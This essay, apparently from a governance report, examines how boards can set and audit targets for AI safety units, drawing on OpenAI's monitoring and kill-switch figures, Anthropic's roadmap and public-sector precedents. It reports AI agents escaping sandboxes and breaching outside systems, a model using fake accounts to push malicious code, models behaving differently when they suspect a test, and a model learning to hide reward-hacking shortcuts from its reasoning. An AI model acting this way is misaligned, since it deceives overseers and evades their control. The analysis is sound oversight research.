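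The new escalation rules don deserve all the credit for this, because everyone at OpenAI had just lived through a public scandal over the same kind of failure, and people are careful after a scandal. The rules will face a harder test in a year or two, when the staff on call may never have heard of the message board. OpenAI also restarted training on its own judgement, and the public learned of it three weeks later, on 23 October, from an announcement covered in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

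#### Anthropic's delay

In August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios. On 30 November, however, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

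Companies rarely delay without an incident, but such delays are valuable because a company that waits for an incident has already let some harm happen. They also depend heavily on the chief executive. Amodei probably had the final say, and no threshold required him to delay, so a chief executive with different views could have started training on time without breaking a rule.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before it uses each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. Companies often let this use begin by default. A new model is most useful to its developer immediately, when testers know least about it, and staff can start using it to build the next one long before any public launch. The wait gives testers a chance to find problems first. For it to work as a safety decision, someone has to review their findings on day 14 and be able to extend the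 wait. If research use begins automatically on day 15, a team that is behind with its testing will have no more power to stop it than before.

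## Setting targets for a safety unit

A safety unit that falls behind with its tests may be badly run, short of staff or short of computing power, and a board needs to know which before it can help. Indicators and targets are one way to find out. An indicator is a quantity that the company tracks, such as the share of its models that the unit has reviewed, and a target is the value that the indicator has to reach.

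### What a target can measure

| Target set on | Example | What a board can learn | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Staff and computing power the unit receives | Whether the company has paid for the work | Whether anyone used the money well |
| Activities | Tests run, models covered | Whether the work took place | Whether the tests could have found the danger |
| Outputs | Safeguards built, recommendations made on time | Whether the unit finished something that others can use | Whether the safeguard will hold or the advice was right |
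| Outcomes | Incidents, harm | Whether something went wrong | Near misses, and how much was luck |

Different people control a safety unit's inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes, so different people should answer for them. The unit can't give itself more computing power, so an input target binds the executives who set its budget. The head of the unit can fairly answer for its activities and most of its outputs. Outcomes also depend on customers, attackers and every other team in the company, so the chief executive should answer for those. If a board makes the head of the unit answer for everything, it will end up blaming that person for other people's decisions.

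### The 20% pledge

The best-known target for AI safety work was an input target. On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, which had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led it. OpenAI promised the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Compute is computing power, mostly time on specialised chips, and researchers can't run large experiments without it.

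OpenAI's safety team apparently got far less than the 20% of computing power it was promised. Six people familiar with the team's work all said it never received anything close to that share (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Its share came out of an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. A New Yorker investigation later put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety*.

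Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever's departure, and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company reassigned the roughly 25 remaining staff and made their work part of its wider research.

Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to him, so the public has mostly heard one side. His sources disagreed about the cause of the shortage. Five said it got worse after the failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, in which Sutskever took part. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start. Several thought only Sutskever had enough influence to get the team its computing power. The written target evidently didn't remove the need for that kind of influence, as a written target should.

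Even with full access to OpenAI's records, an auditor would have struggled to say whether the company was keeping its promise. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI meant to spread the 20% over the four years, and gave three possible readings. Suppose that the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 came to 100 units a year:

| Reading | Units due in each of the four years | Units due after ten months |
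|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | About 17 |
| 5% every year | 5, 5, 5, 5 | About 4 |
| Most of it in the last year | 1, 1, 1, 17 | Less than 1 |

On the last reading, a team that had received 1–2% was still on schedule when OpenAI disbanded it, and nobody could have shown before 2027 that the company had broken its promise.

The pledge was also vague about who would get the computing power. OpenAI promised it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the new team its main research bet and said it expected many teams to contribute. Leike likewise spoke of a commitment to "this effort" in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview recorded that month. OpenAI could therefore have counted related work by almost any team towards the pledge.

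OpenAI didn't publish how much computing power it had secured, so outsiders couldn't calculate 20% of it. The target also applied only to the computing power secured by July 2023, and the company kept growing. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be about 2% of the total two years later.

OpenAI could have avoided most of this by promising the team a specific number of chip-hours each quarter. Someone outside the research leadership could then have told the board how many hours the team received and how many of its requests executives refused. The count of refusals would have been especially useful, because the refusals began long before resignations made the shortage public.

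### Computing power and staff in 2026

The 20% figure in OpenAI's August 2026 statement on its new monitoring is the computing power used for monitoring as a share of the computing power used for the inference being monitored. Inference is the running of a trained model. If monitored inference takes up 30% of a company's computing power, monitoring it uses another 6%. None of that 6% goes to research on controlling future systems, which was the purpose of the Superalignment pledge.

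A ratio like this has an advantage over the 2023 pledge because spending on monitoring rises automatically as the company runs more agents. But it makes a poor minimum, since a team with a wasteful system would meet it while a team that finds a cheaper way to monitor equally well would miss it.

OpenAI wrote in the same statement that it was continuing "to invest aggressively" in alignment research, but it didn't give an amount. After the Hugging Face attack, many projects had to wait until engineers could move them to more secure computing environments, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment projects first. A board could set a target for this kind of priority based, for example, on the average number of days safety projects wait compared with other projects.

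Staff numbers have become harder to interpret. In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety work into its research organisation. In a note to employees quoted by The Next Web, its research chief, Mark Chen, said this would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. That may well be true, but once safety researchers sit in the same teams as everyone else, a company can raise its safety headcount by relabelling people. A staffing target should therefore list posts and their duties.

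Anthropic also moved resources between safety projects in May 2026, when it postponed part of its long-term security research so that staff could work on a broad upgrade of its existing defences. It publicly gave sensible reasons but didn't disclose how large the transfer was.

### Figures that developers now publish

Developers give much more specific figures on how their monitoring operates. Most come from OpenAI, which expanded its system after the Hugging Face attack.

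| What the figure measures | Value | How the company obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of OpenAI's internal coding traffic reviewed | About 99.9%, some 30 minutes later | Live use |
| Summaries of agents' work that people at Anthropic read | About 30 a week | Live use |
| Escape to alert, July incident | About 30 minutes | Replay with new monitors |
| Escape to alert, September incident | Within 15 minutes | Live use |
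| Alert to the start of human review, September | 3 minutes | Live use |
| Detection to stop, September | About 2.5 hours | Live use |
| Instruction to stop until the model's last output | At most 35 seconds | OpenAI's stated limit for a system in use |
| Computing cost of monitoring | About 20% of the inference monitored | OpenAI's estimate |

#### Coverage

The first two figures appear in Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*. Even 99.9% coverage leaves 1,000 of every million sessions unreviewed, and reviewers may find a problem only after an agent's code has become part of the company's software. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that by late October OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and all reinforcement learning and all evaluations of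 models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. In November OpenAI said it monitored all internal deployments that use tools.

If a target is the percentage of activity that is monitored, the board should ask which activity is counted. OpenAI was already reviewing nearly all its coding traffic before the July attack, but the attack began in a hacking evaluation, where the monitors were switched off.

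Anthropic's figure measures human review, which is much scarcer than automated review. Reviewing thirty summaries a week might be plenty if the automated layers pass on 35, but it would cover only 1% of 3,000. A target here would need to include both the number of summaries people review and the number passed on to them.

#### Detection

OpenAI tested its new monitors by replaying the recorded activity from July. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI ran this test itself and has published no independent validation of it. The test was also easier than real use, because OpenAI built the monitors after studying the incident it replayed. The replay also did not test how staff would respond to an alert, including one that arrived while they were asleep.

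The September incident is therefore better evidence, although only one case. The monitors caught a real escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reports. But an automatic mechanism that should have stopped the run didn't work. A staff member stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the first detection, according to *OpenAI עצרה אימונים לאחר שסוכן AI 'ברח' מהמעבדה* on the Israeli news site Srugim. A company whose only target was the time to an alert would have counted the incident as a success.

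Monitors can also miss things, and OpenAI has a good method for estimating how often. Its first layer uses classifiers that take little compute to check for worrying patterns inside the model. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity they don't flag to the next layer for review, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Suppose reviewers find two serious cases in that 5%. All the unflagged activity then probably contains about 40 (2 ÷ 0.05). If the classifiers caught 60 others, they missed about 40% of the total. The estimate is rough with only two cases, and it leaves out anything the reviewers also miss, but a board could still track it over a year.

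The classifiers don't screen frontier training runs or internal Codex traffic, which go straight to the second layer. That layer checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory, so an agent in the middle of a long turn could go unchecked for some time. OpenAI plans to check at least every 30 minutes, and a board could use that limit as a simple target.

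#### Stopping

On 9 November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Every job gets an identity number, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to continue. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores these permissions briefly to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room fails, all requests are refused, so the work stops instead of continuing unsupervised.

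The 35 seconds begin only when a person or monitoring system gives the instruction to stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't published how often it has used Control Room or how many of those stops were false alarms. In September, the slow part was the two and a half hours between detection and the stop. Control Room would have helped if the switch was faulty, but much less if staff were unsure whether to use it.

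These figures can't simply be added up, because they are measured from different moments. The replay was timed from the agents' escape. OpenAI's 30-minute aim for raising an alert is measured from a later point, when its monitoring reveals the activity, and Control Room's measurement starts later still. A board should set one target for the whole interval, from a model's first unauthorised action to its last output, and use the shorter intervals to see how long each stage took.

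### Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic publishes its safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which its Responsible Scaling Policy has required since February 2026. Most of the goals are output targets. Anthropic wants them to be "ambitious, yet achievable", and it wants the public deadlines to get departments to cooperate on work they might otherwise put off.

The version of 19 October 2026 has five goals. By 1 January 2027 Anthropic aims to investigate attacks on its systems with little or no human involvement, and to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of trouble. By 1 July 2027 it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. The other two goals are policy proposals, one on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies (due 15 December 2026) and one on the pace of AI development (due 15 January 2027).

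The company grades itself. It records every change in a dated log and keeps the old goals, with their original wording, in an archive. Many of the archived goals also say how confident the company was of meeting them. The results so far come from Anthropic's *Previous goals*:

| Goal | Original date | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March |
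| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed by 2 April |
| Inventory and costs for an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved" in substance |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Fulfilled, as of 8 July |
| Prototype for proving which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" in full |
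| Systematic checks that Claude follows its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
| Automated attacks on its own safeguards that match human attackers | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

None of these verdicts is "missed". That could mean Anthropic is good at meeting its goals, or that a company that sets its own goals and grades its own work will rarely conclude that it missed them. There is some support for both explanations in the record.

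The goal on automated attacks is the most convincing success, because Anthropic chose the test in advance. It already paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, and it promised an automated system at least as good as all of them together. It then compared the two on eight questions for each of three generations of classifiers, and the system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the human competitions had taken weeks or months. Anthropic had expressed only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. The company judged the result itself, but anyone can see what it measured.

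The constitution goal is the weakest case. Claude's constitution is Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, and the goal was to check training data and behaviour against it. Anthropic did much of this but conceded that it had tested its own alignment arguments less extensively than it intended, and it retired the goal 18 days after the deadline. An independent grader would probably have called this a partial miss. With the goal retired, the roadmap has no dated goal for alignment, one of its four subject areas, while Anthropic considers a replacement.

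One part of that goal was a regular check on a sample of training data. Anthropic stopped running it routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews hadn't already caught. That is a fair reason to stop, but Carlucci and colleagues warned about this habit of removing safeguards because they have never caught anything. A developer could instead keep running such a check occasionally, which takes less effort than running it routinely. Anthropic repeated its own check at least once before retiring the goal, and again found nothing.

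The change of date in May was better practice. Anthropic announced it ten days before the deadline, named the work that would take priority and said it had become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. A board can learn from a missed target when the developer explains it this way. The company also says it will try to avoid weakening a goal merely because it can't achieve it.

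Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that these are public goals and not commitments. He's right that Anthropic faces no particular consequence for missing one. But the unredacted version goes to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees could therefore grade the goals themselves, and their assessment would carry more weight than the company's.

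### British executive agencies

The British government has much longer experience of delegating by written target. In 1988 Kate Jenkins, Karen Caines and Andrew Jackson of the government's Efficiency Unit published *Improving Management in Government: The Next Steps*. They found that ministers were overloaded and that officials running public services had little freedom to manage them. They proposed handing services such as vehicle testing to agencies, each with its own chief executive. Margaret Thatcher's government accepted the plan, and within about a decade more than 100 agencies employed most of the civil service.

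Each agency had a framework document, similar in purpose to a safety unit's mandate. It set out the agency's aims, divided responsibilities between the minister and the chief executive, and listed the chief executive's powers over money and staff. The government reviewed it every few years. Targets were separate and changed annually, so a minister could ask for faster service without revising the framework document.

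Each year the minister set a few key targets, on matters such as waiting times, accuracy and cost, and announced them to Parliament. The chief executive reported the results in a published annual report. The government also published all the agencies' results together, which made it harder to hide a bad year's results. Parliament's Committee of Public Accounts could question the chief executive in person.

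In practice agencies had a good deal of influence over their own targets, because they knew what was achievable and ministers often didn't. A 1991 review by Sir Angus Fraser recommended that each department have a senior official to advise the minister on the agency's targets and performance. A board safety committee needs a similar adviser, because part-time directors without staff will tend to accept whatever targets the safety unit or the chief executive suggests.

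There was no automatic penalty for missing a target. The chief executive had to explain the miss and might lose some performance pay, and the minister could change the next year's target. Serious failures could end a career. The Child Support Agency, which collected payments from absent parents, opened in 1993 and missed its main targets in its first year. Its chief executive, Ros Hepplewhite, resigned in September 1994.

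A chief executive could meet most targets and still be dismissed. While Derek Lewis ran the Prison Service, it met most of its targets and escapes fell sharply. But six prisoners broke out of Whitemoor prison in September 1994, and three more escaped from Parkhurst the following January. Michael Howard, the home secretary, dismissed Lewis in October 1995 after a critical report by Sir John Learmont. Howard maintained that he was responsible for policy and Lewis for operations. Yet Learmont had also found that the Prison Service sent ministers more than 1,000 documents in about four months, which suggests that they were involved in operations. Lewis sued, and the government settled.

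A safety unit is in a similar position, since one disaster will outweigh years of good figures. The board should therefore write down beforehand which events would lead it to investigate, whether or not the unit had met its targets, and whose decisions it would examine. The British model also worked best for services that do the same task many times, such as giving driving tests. Much of a safety unit's work isn't repetitive in this way, so targets can cover only part of it.

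### A worked scorecard

The following scorecard is for an invented developer whose safety unit has 60 staff. The board committee sets the targets each year after hearing from the unit and an outside adviser. If it changes a target during the year, it publishes the old and new versions side by side, as Anthropic does.

| Indicator and definition | Data source | Target | Owner | What a miss triggers |
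|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computing power (input): chip-hours the unit received, as a share of its budget | Computing clusters' scheduling logs | At least 95% each quarter | Head of infrastructure | The unit receives the missing hours next quarter, before any new training run starts |
| 2. Posts filled (input): funded technical posts with someone in them on the quarter's last day | Payroll | At least 90% | Head of personnel | The unit may spend the unused salaries on outside testers |
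| 3. Models reviewed (activity): models the unit reviewed before their first internal use, as a share of all models in internal use | Deployment register, compared with the unit's files | 100% | Head of research | Staff stop using the model until the unit has reviewed it |
| 4. Agents monitored (activity): sessions with tools under live monitoring, as a share of all such sessions | Logs of every request to a model | 100% for hazardous tests, 99.9% for other work | Head of security | The unmonitored work stops, and the unit searches its logs |
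| 5. Advice on time (output): recommendations filed within ten working days of complete papers | Time stamps on the files | At least 90% | Head of the unit | The board committee decides the late cases and asks for the cause |
| 6. Weaknesses repaired (output): serious weaknesses fixed within 30 days, with the original tester's confirmation | Register of test findings | At least 90%, and none open after 60 days | Head of engineering | The company switches off the affected feature |
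| 7. Time to stop (output): from a model's first unauthorised action to its last output, in the slowest of three surprise drills a quarter | Logs of every request to a model | At most 30 minutes | Head of security | Similar work pauses until a new drill succeeds |
| 8. Serious incidents (outcome): times a model entered an outside system, or took control of an internal one, without permission | Incident register and outsiders' reports | None | Chief executive | Similar work stops until the unit and the board committee agree to a restart |

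Only one of the eight targets belongs to the head of the unit. The others belong to the people who can supply the computing power, switch on the monitors or repair the weaknesses. Nobody's bonus should depend on the number of incidents, because staff would then have a reason not to report them.

In each drill, the unit plants a harmless violation in a running job without warning the staff on call. Suppose the three drills in one quarter take 8, 14 and 41 minutes. The average is 21 minutes, well within the limit, but the company misses its target because the slowest drill took 41. The committee would want to know what happened in that drill, since a real incident could just as easily happen on the same shift.

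Suppose also that the unit had a budget of 4 million chip-hours but received 3.4 million, or 85%. It still filed 18 of its 20 recommendations on time, so it only just met its own target. An executive might argue that the unit didn't need the missing 600,000 hours, so the committee should ask the unit which tests it dropped or shortened to meet its deadlines, and whether any of the 18 recommendations relied on them.

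## Why a safety unit's output is hard to measure against benchmarks

A safety unit can file 18 of its 20 recommendations on time and still get several of them wrong, and its board may never find out. The unit exists to prevent harm, but nobody can count the harms that didn't happen. If the unit blocks a release, nobody learns what the model would have done in public. If it approves one and no disaster follows, the approval may have been sound or the company may have been lucky.

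### Work and results that managers can't see

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government agencies into four kinds, based on whether managers can see what their staff do and whether they can see what the work achieves. A safety unit does work of all four kinds.

| Wilson's class | Work visible? | Results visible? | Government example | In a safety unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
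| Production | Yes | Yes | Collecting taxes | Repairing a known weakness |
| Procedural | Yes | No | An army in peacetime | Running the standard tests before a release |
| Craft | No | Yes | An army at war | Tracing and ending an incident |
| Coping | No | No | Police on patrol | Judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

Much of the information a board gets about its safety unit concerns procedure. An army in peacetime can count its exercises but can't find out whether they were the right ones until it fights a war. Wilson observed that managers in this position control how their staff work because they can't judge the results, and so procedures multiply. A safety unit run this way would complete every test on its list even if the list left out the most important danger.

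The unit's most important judgements resemble the work of what Wilson called coping agencies, where managers can observe neither the work nor its results. Directors can read a memo about remaining risk, but they can't observe the reasoning behind it and may never learn whether it was right. Wilson warned that managers of coping agencies tend to focus on whatever they can count, such as a police officer's arrests. He thought these agencies depended heavily on recruiting good people, though it is hard to identify them in advance.

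### What a clean record proves

A company can't easily measure a safety unit's output by counting how often a model misbehaves in tests. The failures that worry the unit most are rare, and it takes a great many tests to show that something is rare.

Suppose a model does something dangerous in a share p of cases. If a unit runs n independent tests, the chance that all of them come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians treat a value of p as ruled out if it would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives is therefore the one for which

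(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean tests, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the unit needs 300,000 clean tests. If each test takes a model eight hours, those tests require 2.4 million hours of running time.

Even one dangerous decision in 100,000 may be too many. By September 2026 Anthropic had analysed more than a billion decisions by its internal agents, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). If one in 100,000 were dangerous, a billion decisions would include 10,000 dangerous ones.

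The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, but they rarely are. Testers usually write a few dozen situations and then vary the details. If 1,000 scenarios consist of 50 situations with 20 variants each, and results within a situation have a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 95 independent scenarios.

Small differences between models are just as hard to establish. Anthropic tested whether its models would use credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment). Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

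Assume that Anthropic ran 1,000 independent scenarios on each model, so that 31 failures compare with 33. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.031 × 0.969 / 1,000 + 0.033 × 0.967 / 1,000) ≈ 0.8 percentage points,

which is four times the difference itself. The newer model could plausibly be 1.7 points better or 1.3 points worse. Anthropic would need about 60,000 scenarios per model before a gap of 0.2 points stood out from chance. An executive who presented the change from 3.3% to 3.1% as progress would be presenting noise. But the older Claude Mythos 5 failed in 39% of scenarios, and no plausible sampling error could explain a gap of that size.

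Similar arithmetic applies to the unit's own record. Suppose 2% of the releases a good unit approves lead to a serious incident, compared with 6% for a poor unit, and the company makes ten releases a year. The good unit has an 82% chance of a year without a serious incident, and the poor one has a 54% chance. A board that initially thought its unit was equally likely to be good or poor would be only 60% sure it was good after one such year. After five such years in a row, it could be 89% sure, but by then the unit would probably have different staff and be testing a very different kind of model.

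### How a target changes the work

These numbers are uncertain, and they can also become misleading when people have a reason to improve them. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control. He was writing about the money supply, but people now apply his observation, known as Goodhart's law, to any measure that becomes a target.

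*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, helps explain why a safety unit's output is hard to measure against benchmarks. The paper models an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure.

Suppose a tester divides 40 hours a week between running known tests and looking for dangers that nobody has thought of. The company needs both, so we can model the value of the week as the hours on one multiplied by the hours on the other. An even split gives 20 × 20 = 400. If the company then pays a bonus for each known test, and the tester has no preference between the two kinds of work, even a small bonus moves all 40 hours to the known tests and the value falls to 40 × 0 = 0. Real testers care about their work and wouldn't go that far, but the bonus still gives them a reason to spend more time on known tests.

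Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when a job combines several tasks, a fixed salary can be better than a bonus even if the employer can measure one of the tasks perfectly. They also suggested giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A developer could set firm deadlines for the engineers who repair known weaknesses and leave those who search for new ones on a fixed salary.

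#### Hospitals and ambulances

England's health service ran something close to a national experiment in judging organisations against benchmarks. From 2001 the government gave each hospital and ambulance organisation zero to three stars, based largely on a few targets, and chief executives of those with no stars risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, examined the results.

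Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Their reported performance improved sharply, but inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" their response times. Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours, and some left patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the target.

One eye hospital met its target for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Holmström and Milgrom described this problem, in which effort shifts from unmeasured tasks to measured ones.

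The targets also did some good. Waits of more than a year for hospital treatment almost disappeared in England but remained common in Wales, which didn't use star ratings. Bevan and Hood couldn't say how much of the overall improvement was real, because nobody had checked the figures systematically. A board that sets targets for a safety unit without paying for such checks won't know how much of any reported improvement is real either.

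#### Texas City

Even an honestly reported measure can mislead if it measures the wrong danger. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting part of BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed through a vent and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

In 2004 the refinery's injury rate was the lowest in the site's history. But an injury rate mostly reflects frequent accidents such as falls and cuts, and is almost no guide to whether a tower is likely to overflow. An independent panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in January 2007 that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its industrial processes were safe.

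The US Chemical Safety Board found that the injury rate was the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus scheme. It also found that flammable vapour had escaped from the same vent system eight times between 1994 and 2004. Counting those releases would have given managers a much better warning. The Baker panel therefore told BP to track signs of weakness in its processes as well as the harm they had already caused.

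An AI developer can make the same mistake. A chatbot's harmful answers are frequent and easy to count, so their rate is a convenient indicator. But a fall in that rate is weak evidence of whether an agent with access to the company's servers might break out of a test.

### Benchmarks that move with the model

Benchmarks for AI safety also have problems that those for refineries and hospitals don't. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues scored dozens of models on general ability and compared those scores with the models' results on benchmarks that researchers had presented as measures of safety. Results on many of these benchmarks, including a well-known test of truthfulness, rose closely with general ability. A unit judged on such a benchmark could report progress each time its company released a more capable model, even if the unit had done nothing to make the model safer.

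IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Anthropic's automated scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fall as its models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Larger models may really behave better, in which case a safety unit can't claim all the credit for the lower scores. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who presented the figures, cautioned that they are harder to interpret because models are increasingly aware of being tested.

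#### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and such recognition is now common. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

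In at least one case, OpenAI found that models behaved worse when they suspected a test, the opposite of what one would expect. Two of its researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real work with Codex. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the results. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

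The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain much of the gap. When they correctly guessed that it tested whether they respected warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it tested whether they resisted malicious instructions planted in their material, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that they could only roughly match test cases to real ones and that six models is a small sample.

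A board therefore can't correct for test awareness by lowering every score, because the error can go either way and may change with each model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also warns that a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. Models can recognize even simulations built from real conversations when the simulated tools respond inconsistently.

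Models' awareness of being tested also makes it hard to tell whether a safety unit's work has succeeded. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason was improved training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If the models have only become better at recognising tests, the improved results don't show that Anthropic's safety staff fixed the problem.

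Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. This is sensible, because a company that excused such behaviour could use the same excuse for almost any failure.

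#### A penalty that hid the problem

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a clear case of Goodhart's law in a training run. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut means getting a high grade without doing the task properly, for example by tampering with the check. The penalty could train the model to stop writing about shortcuts even if it kept taking them.

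*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

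A manager who tracked only what the model wrote would have reported a large improvement while the model's behaviour got worse. Monitors that read the model's reasoning would also have become less effective, because more than a third of the shortcuts would not have shown up in it. Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

Successful safeguards can also hide evidence. OpenAI points out that when a safeguard blocks an action, the company learns less about what the model would have done. For failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, the company gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for ways to make a model misbehave. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost ones. Such searches are probably more useful than another thousand ordinary tests, but they don't produce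 a failure rate, because the agents deliberately seek out failures. If they find twice as many problems this year as last year, the models may be worse or the search may be better.

### Scores from outside

Several organisations publish scores for whole companies, which a board might hope to use instead of its own unit's figures. One of the most detailed assessments, SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process.

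Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A framework that combined the best provision any company had on each criterion would score 54%. A low score shows how much a company has not put in writing, but it doesn't prove negligence, because the standard was deliberately demanding. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, for example.

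These scores are based on documents, so, as Stelling and colleagues explain, a company with good unpublished practices may score too low, while one that ignores its own promises may score too high. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. The scores also don't reflect quality, since a company gets credit for having a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything.

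The ranking is also fragile. The overall score gives each of the four areas equal weight, and Anthropic's lead comes entirely from governance and treatment of risks, where it scored 49% and 41% against OpenAI's 35% and 38%. If governance counted half as much as each of the other areas, OpenAI would lead by 33% to 32%. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but another project, AI Lab Watch, used a wider range of evidence and gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had also helped G42, which came third, write its framework, as the researchers disclose.

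The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index, which Stelling and colleagues describe as having 33 indicators in six areas. A panel of experts grades companies on their published policies, benchmark results and answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade, a C+. The index is closer to a judgement of conduct than a review of documents alone would be, but the panel still depends on what companies choose to disclose, and a single letter grade covers both current harms and preparations for much more capable systems.

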